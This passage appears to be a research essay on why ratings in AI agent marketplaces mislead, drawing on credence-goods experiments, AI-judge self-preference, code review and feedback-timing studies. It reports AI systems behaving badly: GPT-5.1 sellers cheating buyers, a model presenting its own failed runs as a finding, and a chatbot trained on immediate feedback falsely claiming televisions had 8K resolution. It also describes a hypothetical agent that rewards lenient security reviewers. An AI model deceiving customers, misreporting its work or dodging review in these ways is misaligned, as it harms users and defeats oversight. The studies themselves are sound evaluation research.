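Two of these already have close parallels in AI services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested services that resell access to well-known language models, usually at a discount. Buyers have no direct way to check which model answered. The paper compared the style of answers from three resellers with that of the genuine models, and 11 of the 24 model endpoints failed the check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through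 the resellers. The style comparison is evidence of substitution, not proof, and three resellers are a small sample, but a gap that large is undertreatment whatever the cause.

*CoIn* (2025) identifies a risk of overcharging in models that reason at length before they answer but hide the reasoning. Providers charge for the hidden text, which is often more than ten times as long as the answer, and the customer can't count it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats paid language models as credence goods for a similar reason, and argues that providers have a significant financial incentive to overcharge. Overtreatment could be, for example, a full legal review of a routine email, sold to an assistant that can't tell whether the email needed one.

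Dulleck and colleagues tested whether reputation restrains such cheating, in an experiment with 936 students who traded for real money. Each buyer has either a big or a small problem, with equal chances, and doesn't know which. A solved problem is worth 10 points. The seller learns what the problem is and chooses a thorough treatment, which costs the seller 6 points and fixes both problems, or a basic one, which costs 2 and fixes only the small problem. Either side can earn 1.6 points by not trading. Sellers set their own prices, most often 6 points for the basic treatment and 8 for the thorough one. At those prices the possible results are:

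| Problem | Treatment given | Price charged | Seller earns | Buyer earns | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big | Thorough | 8 | 2 | 2 | Honest |
| Small | Basic | 6 | 4 | 4 | Honest |
| Big | Basic | 8 | 6 | −8 | Undertreatment |
| Small | Thorough | 8 | 2 | 2 | Overtreatment |
| Small | Basic | 8 | 6 | 2 | Overcharging |

Buyers learn only what they earned. A buyer who loses 8 points knows that the seller cheated. A buyer who gains 2 may have had an honest seller who fixed a big problem, a seller who overtreated or one who overcharged, and can't tell which.

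When traders were paired at random and there were no rules against cheating, sellers undertreated 53% of the buyers with big problems. When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, sellers undertreated 56%, but overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. When buyers could also choose between four sellers, undertreatment was 73% without recognition and 64% with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Making sellers liable for fixing the problem had a far larger effect. Trade rose from 45% to 82% of possible deals, and traders realised 84% of the possible gains, up from 18%.

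Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found large benefits from reputation in a similar game. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what buyers could see. In the game Huck, Lünser and Tyran used, every buyer needs the high quality, so buyers always discover cheating. In the game Dulleck and colleagues used, a seller who gives everyone the basic treatment goes undetected whenever the problem is small, so a good record is worth less. This comparison is between separate experiments, but it agrees with the restaurant evidence.

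This game and the weak effect of reputation in it don't carry over directly to a marketplace score, because reputation in the game was private, with each buyer knowing only their own history with a seller. A public record could reveal much more. Half the problems in the game are small, so if a seller always gives the basic treatment, the chance that ten unrelated buyers all have small problems and notice nothing is about one in a thousand. Pooled bills could also expose overcharging that no single buyer can prove, because a seller who charges everyone for the thorough treatment would stand out. Dulleck and colleagues leave open whether public records would work better, and mention that Huck, Lünser and Tyran found no difference between private and public histories.

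Pooling ratings also works only if some raters notice the failure. Buyers in the experiment learned immediately whether their problem was solved. But ten clients with the same mistranslated liability clause would all have given five stars on delivery day, so combining their ratings would not have revealed the error.

### GPT-5.1 as buyer and seller

Erlei and Meub ran the same game with AI agents in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. Four experts and four consumers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds, and the researchers repeated each version of the market 15 times. The treatment costs, the value of a solved problem and the consumers' alternative of 1.6 were the same as for the students. An expert without customers earned nothing. Reputation was again private, and consumers could recognise individual experts from round to round in only some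 versions of the market.

The experts' instructions also varied. Some experts had no stated objective. Others had to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, or maximise the total payoff for both sides. The table shows how often experts undertreated big problems and how much each consumer earned per round, with the students' results from the matching version for comparison.

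| Sellers | Undertreatment, no reputation | Undertreatment, reputation | Consumer earnings, no reputation | Consumer earnings, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 86.7% | 1.61 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | 5.55 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% | 6.23 | 6.42 |

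Reputation changed undertreatment by 13 percentage points at most, while a sentence in the prompt changed it by more than 90. Reputation didn't reliably help consumers, who gained from it when experts had no objective but lost when experts were self-interested. Its effect on overcharging is less clear. For experts without an objective, overcharging rose from 62% to 100% in the comparison with the students, but a separate analysis of what experts intended to charge shows a slight fall.

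Buyers were responsible for much of the trouble. Consumers who faced self-interested experts and could recognise them earned 0.87 per round, when they could have had 1.6 by staying out of the market, and they kept coming back. Erlei and Meub conclude that these consumers looked at whether prices were low but hardly considered how those prices affected experts' incentives. The thorough treatment cost the expert 6 points, but its price in these markets settled at roughly 4 to 6. A careful buyer would have been wary of a low price, because an expert who treated a big problem honestly would have lost money or, at best, broken even.

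A score disciplines vendors only if somebody sees the fault and buyers also go elsewhere. The consumers could see that their problem remained unsolved and which expert had failed to solve it, yet experts still faced little penalty. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and newer models may well be better at choosing vendors, but that should be tested on the agents that do the buying in a given market.

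Liability also worked for the AI agents in single-round markets. All consumers traded when it was in place, whatever the experts' objective, whereas they refused to trade in most versions without it. Erlei and Meub did not run the 16-round market with liability because they judged that it had already solved the problem, so the human experiment is the only one here that tests liability over repeated trades.

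In both experiments, liability was a rule that removed undertreatment from the seller's options, which a court can't do. Dulleck and colleagues note that strict liability requires that someone can prove the outcome, which is often hard in medicine, for example. The shop owner would have to show that the clause was wrong when she received it and that the translation caused her loss. But she could do this after the loss appeared, and the threat of liability would cover the row in her list that the rating leaves out.

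### What an agent can check that a human buyer cannot

Diners and students may be poor stand-ins for a delegating agent, which can read a log of everything that happened, repeat a job for a few cents, and compare two long documents line by line. Some credence qualities for people could therefore become experience qualities for agents, which might make agents' ratings better than ours.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested AI customer-service agents for a shop and an airline in conversations with simulated customers. A largely automatic check of the final result, such as whether the right booking had changed in the database, determined whether the agent had done what the customer needed. Three people who didn't know the results then rated 150 of the conversations. They were satisfied with 40, but the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%). The failure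 rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so a satisfied rating carried almost no information about success. Ratings of clarity and perceived helpfulness predicted success no better. One agent that the researchers had cut off after six steps completed none of its tasks but still received an average rating of 4.6 out of 7.

AI judges did no better when given the same limited information. A judge given the conversation without the task or the agent's tool calls (its commands to other software) had an AUC of 0.49, no better than a coin toss. A judge also given the task and tool calls reached 0.73. Of the conversations it approved, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations in that larger set.

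Bodhwani and colleagues asked the better-informed judge to put policy and task completion first, but asked the other judge how the conversation felt to a shopper. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the different instructions rather than the extra information. When two agents' true success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the better-informed judge preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, against less than 1% for pairs further apart. Averaging four judges left that error rate at 31%, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. A buyer would be choosing among vendors in the top half of the field, where more than half of the pairs were that close.

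A marketplace rater will also rarely see as much as the researchers, who had the full transcripts. A delegating agent gets the vendor's answer but, as Mittal (2026) notes in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, can't inspect the model or software behind it. Mittal gives a hypothetical but plausible example, similar to the shop owner's, in which a planning agent hires another agent to summarise the indemnification clauses in a contract. The summary is fluent but confuses who must compensate whom. The call succeeds, the format is right, and the planner has no sign of a problem.

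When logs are missing, an agent can still test the vendor. Mittal suggests sending a task with a known answer before the real one, which is essentially how Zhang and colleagues caught the resellers' poor performance on medical questions. For the contract, the assistant could send a liability clause that a lawyer has already translated. Such a test makes part of a credence quality visible before purchase. Good tests cost money to design, though, and a vendor can switch to a cheaper model after passing.

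The assistant can also rerun the work, which is more useful for some tasks than others. A second price feed will show whether a price look-up was right, and the assistant can run a program's tests. In these cases it can judge the result better than most human buyers can, and ratings based on such checks deserve more trust. A second translation of the liability clause is less useful. If the assistant and the vendor use similar models, they may misread the clause in the same way, and Mittal warns that agents with shared training data tend to fail together. If the two translations differ, the assistant knows something is wrong but still needs a lawyer to say which version is right.

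The list should therefore record what the rater checked as well as what it could have checked. The shop owner's assistant could compare the two texts, and it might have caught an obvious mistranslation of the everyday wording. It gave five stars within a minute, and the rating has no field to record whether it compared them. Unless the rater attaches the result of a check, a buyer should treat the rating as evidence only of qualities that nobody could miss, such as whether the file arrived and opened.

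## Compare what the rater rewards with what the principal wants

Even if the shop owner's assistant could assess every quality on her list, including the legal effect of each clause, its rating could still lead her to the wrong vendor, because the assistant may give speed more weight than she does.

For example, two translation vendors might each be scored from 0 to 10 on accuracy and speed. Vendor X gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for speed, and vendor Y gets 6 for accuracy and 9 for speed. A shop owner can wait a day for the translation of a contract that will bind her for years, so she gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and speed 0.2. Her assistant needs the file for other steps, and so gives accuracy only 0.3 and speed 0.7.

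| | Vendor X | Vendor Y | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6 | X |
| Assistant | 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.2 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.1 | Y |

The shop owner and her assistant agree about every fact but rank the two vendors in opposite orders because they weight accuracy differently. The vendors tie when accuracy has a weight of 4/7 (about 0.57), and one of the two raters gives it more than that while the other gives it less. If the owner picks the vendor her assistant rated higher, she loses 1.6 points on her own scale.

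How often this happens depends on how accuracy and speed go together across vendors. Let *p* be the principal's weight on accuracy, *q* the rater's, and *c* the correlation between accuracy and speed. If both qualities vary equally across vendors, the correlation between the rater's assessment and the principal's is

$$\mathrm{corr}(R,Y)=\frac{pq+(1-p)(1-q)+c\,[p(1-q)+q(1-p)]}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2+2cp(1-p)}\;\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2+2cq(1-q)}}.$$

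With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.3 and qualities that roughly follow bell curves, this gives:

| Accurate vendors tend to be | Correlation | Pairs of vendors ranked in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (*c* = 0.5) | 0.85 | 82% |
| Neither fast nor slow (*c* = 0) | 0.61 | 71% |
| Slow (*c* = −0.5) | 0.16 | 55% |

The wrong weights do a lot of harm where careful work takes time, as it probably does with contracts, but little harm in a market where good vendors are good at everything.

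Equal weights can be a poor choice when adding up scores on several criteria. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 sales conversations between human consultants and parents on a Chinese matchmaking platform. An AI judge scored each conversation on seven qualities, and the researchers compared the scores with whether the parent later paid. How well the consultant drew out the parent's needs correlated with payment at 0.37, while how well the consultant remembered earlier details correlated at 0.02. The equally weighted total correlated at only 0.27. New weights raised this to 0.35, but the researchers chose them using the same 60 conversations, which inflates the result.

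Payment is also the outcome that matters to the platform, whereas parents pay up to 1,688 yuan a year in the hope of finding a partner for a son or daughter. A total score tuned to predict payment could favour consultants who sell well over those who find good matches.

A score can end up with the wrong weights in three ways. The rater may check something simpler than the principal's aim, such as whether the job finished on time, cost little or arrived in the right format. The rater may also judge by its own interests or tastes. Or each rater may serve its own principal faithfully, but the marketplace pools ratings made for principals who want different things. A buyer needs to know which of these problems affects a score, because fixing one may not fix the others.

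### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to study simple checks, because many projects come with automatic tests that an agent can run in seconds. The principal usually wants code that passes these tests and also satisfies the maintainers, who look after the project and decide which changes to merge.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%, so some of their rejections were a matter of taste or chance. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers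 would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes broke project conventions or were needlessly long. Others damaged code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the original problem.

METR's results suggest that the tests overrated some models more than others, which matters because a gap of this size would still leave the models in the right order if it were the same for all of them. On the same 95 tasks, GPT-5 produced 61 changes that passed the tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of passing changes rose from 51 to 60, so an agent that rated by the tests would have reported an improvement, but the number that maintainers would also accept hardly changed.

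Some of this gap may be easy to close. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The changes were also small. The human versions averaged about 17 lines, versus more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison of tests with code review.

Newer models still produce work that looks finished but isn't. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements the group sets for its staff. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A delegating agent that checked only whether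 the report was complete and contained a finding would have approved it. A quick check may be enough for simpler jobs. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

Users' own ratings can also disagree with test results. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that asked for one to five stars after each piece of work. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching kinds of task. For writing code from scratch, GPT-5 led by 19% on the benchmark, while Claude led by about 18% among users. In an earlier comparison between Claude Sonnet 4 and its predecessor, benchmarks and users mostly agreed, with a correlation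 of 0.66 across the seven kinds of task. Some kinds had only a few dozen ratings, so their figures are rough, but a buyer couldn't have known beforehand in which comparison the benchmarks would agree with users.

### Motorists who reward a lenient garage

Better checks don't help if the rater would rather not find a fault. In California's vehicle emission tests, the motorist's position resembles that of a delegating agent. The state wants clean air and requires a certificate every two years. The motorist chooses a private garage and pays it to do the test. The motorist wants a pass, because failing means paying for repairs that do them little good.

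Vehicle inspectors can help a car pass by warming up the engine before they measure the exhaust, or by being lenient when they look under the bonnet. In *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, Hubbard (1998) found that motorists could generally give garages a reason to help them pass. About 40% of cars failed when state officials tested them at the roadside, compared with about 20% at private inspections. However, newer cars inspected at dealers were no less likely to fail than in the official tests when a warranty paid for the repairs, which supports the view that private inspectors were serving motorists' interests.

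Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, then looked at how customers rewarded leniency. He matched 1992 inspections in Fresno with the same cars' inspections two years earlier. Among cars tested both times at one of 29 neighbouring garages, 72% of those that passed the first inspection returned to the same garage, compared with 56% of those that failed. After adjusting for prices and other differences between garages, he estimated that motorists were 30% more likely to choose a garage where they had passed. He also estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit.

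Motorists also seem to have told each other which garages were lenient. Regulators had withheld garages' failure rates from the public, yet garages that failed more cars attracted fewer customers, even after Hubbard controlled for each motorist's own previous result. A public star rating would presumably have helped motorists find the lenient garages faster.

Competition can make this worse. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle emission tests and found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

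Reputation did work for motorists in California. Garages earn money from repairs, so they had a reason to fail cars that should have passed, but the fear of losing customers held them back. This protected motorists from unnecessary repairs, but the same pressure let dirty cars through, which was a bad outcome for the state. A score built from motorists' ratings would therefore have tracked the motorist's outcome fairly well and the state's badly, and higher scores might even have gone with worse outcomes for the state.

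An AI agent could easily be in the same position as the motorist. Suppose a company requires a security review before it releases any software, and the agent in charge of the release hires the reviewer. The agent's task is complete when the reviewer signs off, so a reviewer who finds a flaw delays the task and gives the agent more work. If the agent's ratings reflect how smoothly the job went, reviewers who approve everything will get the highest scores, even though the company should avoid them.

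The firm that runs an assistant may have interests too. If it charges the shop owner a flat monthly fee and pays vendors itself, it gains whenever the assistant favours a cheap vendor. If a vendor pays it a commission, it gains when the assistant gives that vendor five stars. California tried to address a similar problem with covert audits, in which officials brought in cars designed to fail and cited the garages that passed them. Agent marketplaces could use independent auditors in a similar way.

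### AI raters and their own work

A rater may also favour some vendors without gaining anything from it. If the shop owner's assistant and the translation agent run on the same language model, the assistant is rating work similar to its own. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own answers *self-preference*, and they disagree about how strong this tendency is.

The difficulty is that a model may rank its own answers first because they really are the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by having eight models judge the same set of answers. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and then each model ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

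$$\text{bias}=\text{average rank from the other seven judges}-\text{rank from its own model}.$$

If the model that wrote an answer ranks it third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the bias is 2. Because every judge ranks the same answer, a high rank for a strong answer doesn't by itself count as evidence of bias.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, including models whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. On a list of eight, 1.22 places is about half a standard deviation, enough to change which of two similar vendors comes first. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by 0.09 places, so hiding vendors' names from raters is unlikely to solve the problem for a marketplace.

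A plausible explanation is that a model judges answers by the same standards it uses to write them. The model might sometimes be right where the other seven are wrong, and the measure would not show this because it compares judges with one another, not with results for patients. But vendors who share the rater's standards would still have an advantage, whatever the principal's standards are.

Two other studies suggest that earlier research exaggerated self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that weak judges make mistakes on hard questions, and that some of these mistakes happen to favour their own answers. Correcting for the quality of the judge reduced measured self-preference by almost 99% on average on a set of mathematics problems. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though, most of the 11 models still showed clear self-preference. *Self-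 and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after allowing for differences in quality. Much of the apparent effect came from two judges that gave inflated marks and barely distinguished good work from bad.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found across 20 models that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

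In a marketplace, the rater and the vendor will more often be models from the same family than the same model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models from their own family even when given a detailed list of criteria, and other work in which they favoured models that behave like them. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight preference of this kind when models judged stories. The effect varies so much between tasks that a figure from medical questions can't be applied to legal translation, so a marketplace would have to measure it on its own jobs. If most raters run on one model, they will also share the preference, and more ratings can't remove the resulting error.

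### Ratings made for other people's aims

Suppose that every rater checks carefully, has no interests of its own and knows exactly what its principal wants. Vendors X and Y both serve two kinds of customer. Some need work on contracts and give accuracy a weight of 0.8, and the rest need the gist of an email quickly and give it 0.3. If contract customers supply a fifth of each vendor's ratings, X averages 6.6 and Y averages 7.8. The marketplace therefore recommends Y to everyone, although every contract customer would be better off with X. X ranks higher only when contract customers supply more than 54% of the ratings.

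Ratings can also mislead when customers choose well. If all the contract customers go to X and all the email customers go to Y, X averages 8.2 and Y averages 8.1. Each rating is honest, but the vendors look almost equally good, and a new contract customer who therefore picks Y will get a service worth 6.6 to them.

The OpenHands ratings show how this could mislead a buyer. Users rated GPT-5 about 8% below Claude Sonnet 4 overall. But Chen, Malhotra and colleagues found that users rated GPT-5 24% higher for repairing failing automatic builds, in which a server tests every new change to a project. Someone who needed only that kind of repair should probably have hired GPT-5 despite its lower overall score, though the same caution about small samples applies.

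A marketplace can reduce this problem by publishing separate marks for accuracy and speed and letting each buyer apply their own weights. The shop owner could then calculate 8.2 for X and 6.6 for Y. The tags in ERC-8004 already allow separate marks, and agent.reviews collects three. This works only if raters mean the same thing by "accuracy". A customer who had an email translated may give 9 for accuracy because the gist was right, but the shop owner can learn little from that mark about how well the agent would translate a liability clause. The record would also have to include what the customer used the translation for.

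### Whether a loyal agent would solve this

A natural objection to much of this is that a good delegating agent acts for its principal, so if the shop owner tells her assistant that legal accuracy matters most, its ratings should reflect that. On this view, the remedy for bad ratings is a better-aligned assistant, one that faithfully pursues its principal's aims, and AI companies are already working on that.

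The objection is most convincing when the agent has interests of its own, since a loyal assistant would ignore a commission. Instructions can also have large effects, as they did on Erlei and Meub's AI sellers. But loyalty helps only if the agent serves the person whose outcome the score should follow. A perfectly loyal agent working for a California motorist would find the most lenient garage and give it five stars. In the security example, an agent loyal to the team that wants to release its software could still work against the company that requires the review.

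Instructions alone are also unlikely to eliminate self-preference. Ansari and colleagues asked the judges to act as expert doctors, use only the question and the answers, and not try to identify who wrote them. All eight still favoured their own answers.

Loyalty helps with simple checks that the agent could have made but didn't. An assistant that knew the contract mattered might have compared the two texts, but it still couldn't have judged the liability clause. It would also need to understand well what the shop owner wants, and current evidence on whether assistants do is mixed.

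Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, asked 40 people to do two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant. They then gave AI agents each person's background, shopping goals and priorities, and had them repeat the tasks in that person's place. The agents usually matched the people on whether to buy something, but chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. A different product could have suited the person just as well, so this figure may overstate how badly the agents chose. The agents rated their satisfaction with the chosen product at 3.97 out of 5 on average, against 4.5 for the people. Yet their written comments were more uniformly positive and rarely mentioned frustrations like that of one shopper, who complained that Rufus had got their gender wrong and offered the wrong clothes.

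AI judges also rated the OpenHands sessions more harshly than users did. Harshness alone would not matter, but the judges also ranked the sessions differently. Their ratings correlated with users' ratings at only 0.14 to 0.23, even though they had the full record of each session. Users' ratings are noisy, so no judge could have matched them closely, but simple statistical models trained on past ratings reached 0.24 to 0.29. The AI judges did not have each user's personal instructions, so an assistant that has worked for someone for years might do better still.

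Even when instructions are clear, a model's own standards can affect its ratings. *Iterating Toward Better Search* (2026) gave two leading models identical instructions for scoring shopping conversations and found systematic differences in how they judged. Garg found that training a model to have a different character changed the scores it gave to identical stories. Two shop owners with the same aims but different assistants could therefore leave different ratings for the same translation.

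Loyalty can also make an agent a less careful rater. Once the shop owner has her contract, a thorough check for the rating costs her money and mostly benefits strangers. An assistant that cares only about her interests has little reason to pay for it unless she expects to hire the vendor again or the marketplace covers the cost.

Loyalty doesn't help with pooled ratings, because those can go wrong even when every agent is perfectly loyal. It might even make the score harder to use, since each agent would rate the work by what its own principal wants. If all raters checked only whether the file arrived on time, a buyer would at least know what five stars meant.

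A marketplace can test its raters directly. It could show principals pairs of finished jobs, with enough expert help to judge them, and ask which they would rather have received. The delegating agents would then rate the same jobs without seeing the answers. If the two sides choose the same job in a share *a* of the pairs, the bell-curve formula used for the Amazon ratings, turned around, gives an estimated correlation of

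$$r=\sin\!\left(\pi\,(a-\tfrac{1}{2})\right).$$

Agreement on 60% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. With 50 pairs, chance could move the agreement by 14 percentage points either way, so the test needs several hundred pairs.

Repeating the test under different conditions would help find the cause. If agreement rises when the agents get more time and money to check the work, their checks were too simple. If it rises when the vendors run on a different model from the rater, self-preference is a likely cause. If it rises when somebody with no stake in a quick approval gives the ratings, the agents' own interests are a likely cause. If each agent agrees with its own principal but the marketplace's score does not, the problem is how the marketplace pools the ratings, and the shop owner should ask for the ratings from other people who were about to sign a contract.

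## Compare the date of the rating with the date of the consequences

An assistant that shared the shop owner's priorities exactly would still have rated the translation a minute after it arrived, eight months before the liability clause cost her anything. How much this matters for a given kind of work depends on how long faults usually take to appear compared with the *rating window*, the time after delivery in which a rating can still reflect a fault.

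### How many faults a rating window catches

The simplest assumption is that hidden faults surface at a constant rate, so a fault that nobody has noticed yet is as likely to appear next week as in any later week. If the average delay is *m* days, the share of faults that surface within *t* days is

$$1-e^{-t/m}.$$

The shop owner's fault took about 240 days. If that is the average for translated contracts, the shares are:

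| Rating window | Faults that surface in time |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.0003% |
| 14 days | 6% |
| 180 days | 53% |
| 365 days | 78% |
| 553 days | 90% |

These are shares of the faults that surface eventually. Some never do, and no window catches those.

The shop owner recorded her costs only during the first year, so the count excludes later faults. Of the faults counted, a 14-day window includes about 7% and a 180-day window includes about two thirds.

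Assuming a constant rate is not quite right for contracts, because a liability clause is unlikely to hurt anyone before the supplier has delivered something. If the first delivery comes 90 days after signing, and faults then surface at a constant rate over an average of another 150 days, the overall average is still 240 days. But the 14-day window now catches no faults, and the 180-day window catches 45% of them. So it helps to know the earliest date a fault could appear, as well as the average delay.

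A marketplace can easily underestimate the delay. If it accepts complaints for 180 days and averages the delays in those it receives, it will get about 79 days instead of 240, because slower complaints come too late to count. The 180-day window would then seem generous. To find the mistake, the marketplace would have to follow some jobs for much longer than 180 days.

If every vendor's faults surface equally fast, a short window mainly adds noise. Suppose one vendor has hidden faults in 10% of its contracts and another has them in 2%. In a 14-day window, faults appear in 0.57% and 0.11% of their jobs, which ranks the vendors correctly. After 100 jobs, the worse vendor still has a 57% chance of a clean record, but more jobs would solve this.

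More rated jobs don't correct the scores when some vendors' faults take longer to notice than others'. For example, vendor C might make careless mistakes in 4% of contracts, which clients notice after 20 days on average, while vendor D makes legal errors in 10% of contracts, which clients notice after 400 days on average.

| Rating window | Vendor C's visible faults | Vendor D's visible faults |
|---|---|---|
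| 14 days | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 180 days | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| 365 days | 4.0% | 6.0% |

Vendor D looks better until day 204, no matter how many contracts each vendor translates. An owner who knows the length of the window also has a reason to fix only the faults that show up within it.

### Shopping advice rated before and after the outcome

Researchers have tested experimentally what happens when an AI system learns to please raters who haven't seen the outcome yet. AI companies train chatbots partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how the timing of that feedback changes what a chatbot learns.

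In the main setting, a chatbot advises a shop customer on three products of one type, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and buys one product or nothing.

The researchers scored the customer's outcome, which they call true utility, as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 scores 0.67. Satisfaction was a rating from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

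A larger language model played the customer. In one version, it gave feedback straight after the conversation. In the other, called *hindsight simulation*, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought really had 8K resolution.

With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell. For one chatbot, Llama 2 7B, satisfaction ended at 0.97 and utility at −0.71. In one example, the chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. When the same model was trained with simulated hindsight instead, satisfaction ended lower, at 0.41, but utility ended higher, at 0.18.

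The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own model simulated them, utility still reached 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that errors in the simulation don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This suggests that a marketplace may do better with a measure the vendor can't influence, even if it is less precise.

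The researchers then tested two versions of another model, Llama 3 8B, on 200 people. Each participant talked to one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
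|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A marketplace that had only the first row would have listed the two chatbots as equals. People's first ratings correlated with their utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other. An early rating may therefore be a fair guide to a vendor unless someone has tuned it to please early raters.

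Both chatbots were small, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are little evidence of how a current model would behave. The experiment also concerned training, whereas a marketplace uses ratings to choose between finished vendors. Similar pressure could arise in a marketplace if owners adjust their agents to raise their scores, but the experiment did not test this. Participants learned the outcome within the same session, and it concerned a feature that was easy to check.

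*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, found that users often skip the thumbs-up button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it after the final answer. A system trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers judged these signals unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers. A translation agent that stops to ask which country's law governs the contract could get fewer good ratings for the same reason.

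*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) and *Position* (2026), which favours optimising language models for users' well-being, both argue that feedback from a single session rewards immediate approval over later outcomes. *CharacterFlywheel* is stronger evidence because it draws on real users, but the delays it describes last minutes rather than months.

### Calculus students and their professors

Human ratings can also favour quick results when the benefits of the work come later. Carrell and West studied this in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), using data on 10,534 students who attended the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007.

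The academy is unusually well suited to the question. It assigns students to calculus professors at random, so a popular professor can't attract the strongest students. Everyone takes the same exams, and each professor marks one question for all students, so a lenient marker can't favour their own class. Students must then take further courses in mathematics, physics and engineering that build on calculus, even if they plan to study history.

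Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' results in the calculus course and in later courses, then ranked the professors by both estimates and by students' evaluations. The evaluations correlated at 0.36 with results in the calculus course and at −0.31 with results in later courses. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in the evaluations and seventh for results in the calculus course.

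The positive correlation shows that students could tell who was helping them pass calculus. The negative correlation is less certain. When Carrell and West directly estimated the relationship between professors' effects on current and later results, it was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the study, which covered more subjects, concluded only that evaluations were "poor predictors of follow-on course achievement". The differences between professors were also small, since a professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by about 5% of a standard deviation in both current and later courses. It is therefore safer to conclude that the evaluations failed to identify the professors who helped students later than to conclude that students systematically gave those professors lower ratings.

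Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Some professors may have taught to the exam, which they all saw in advance, while more experienced ones taught a broader course. Students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards to make up for it.

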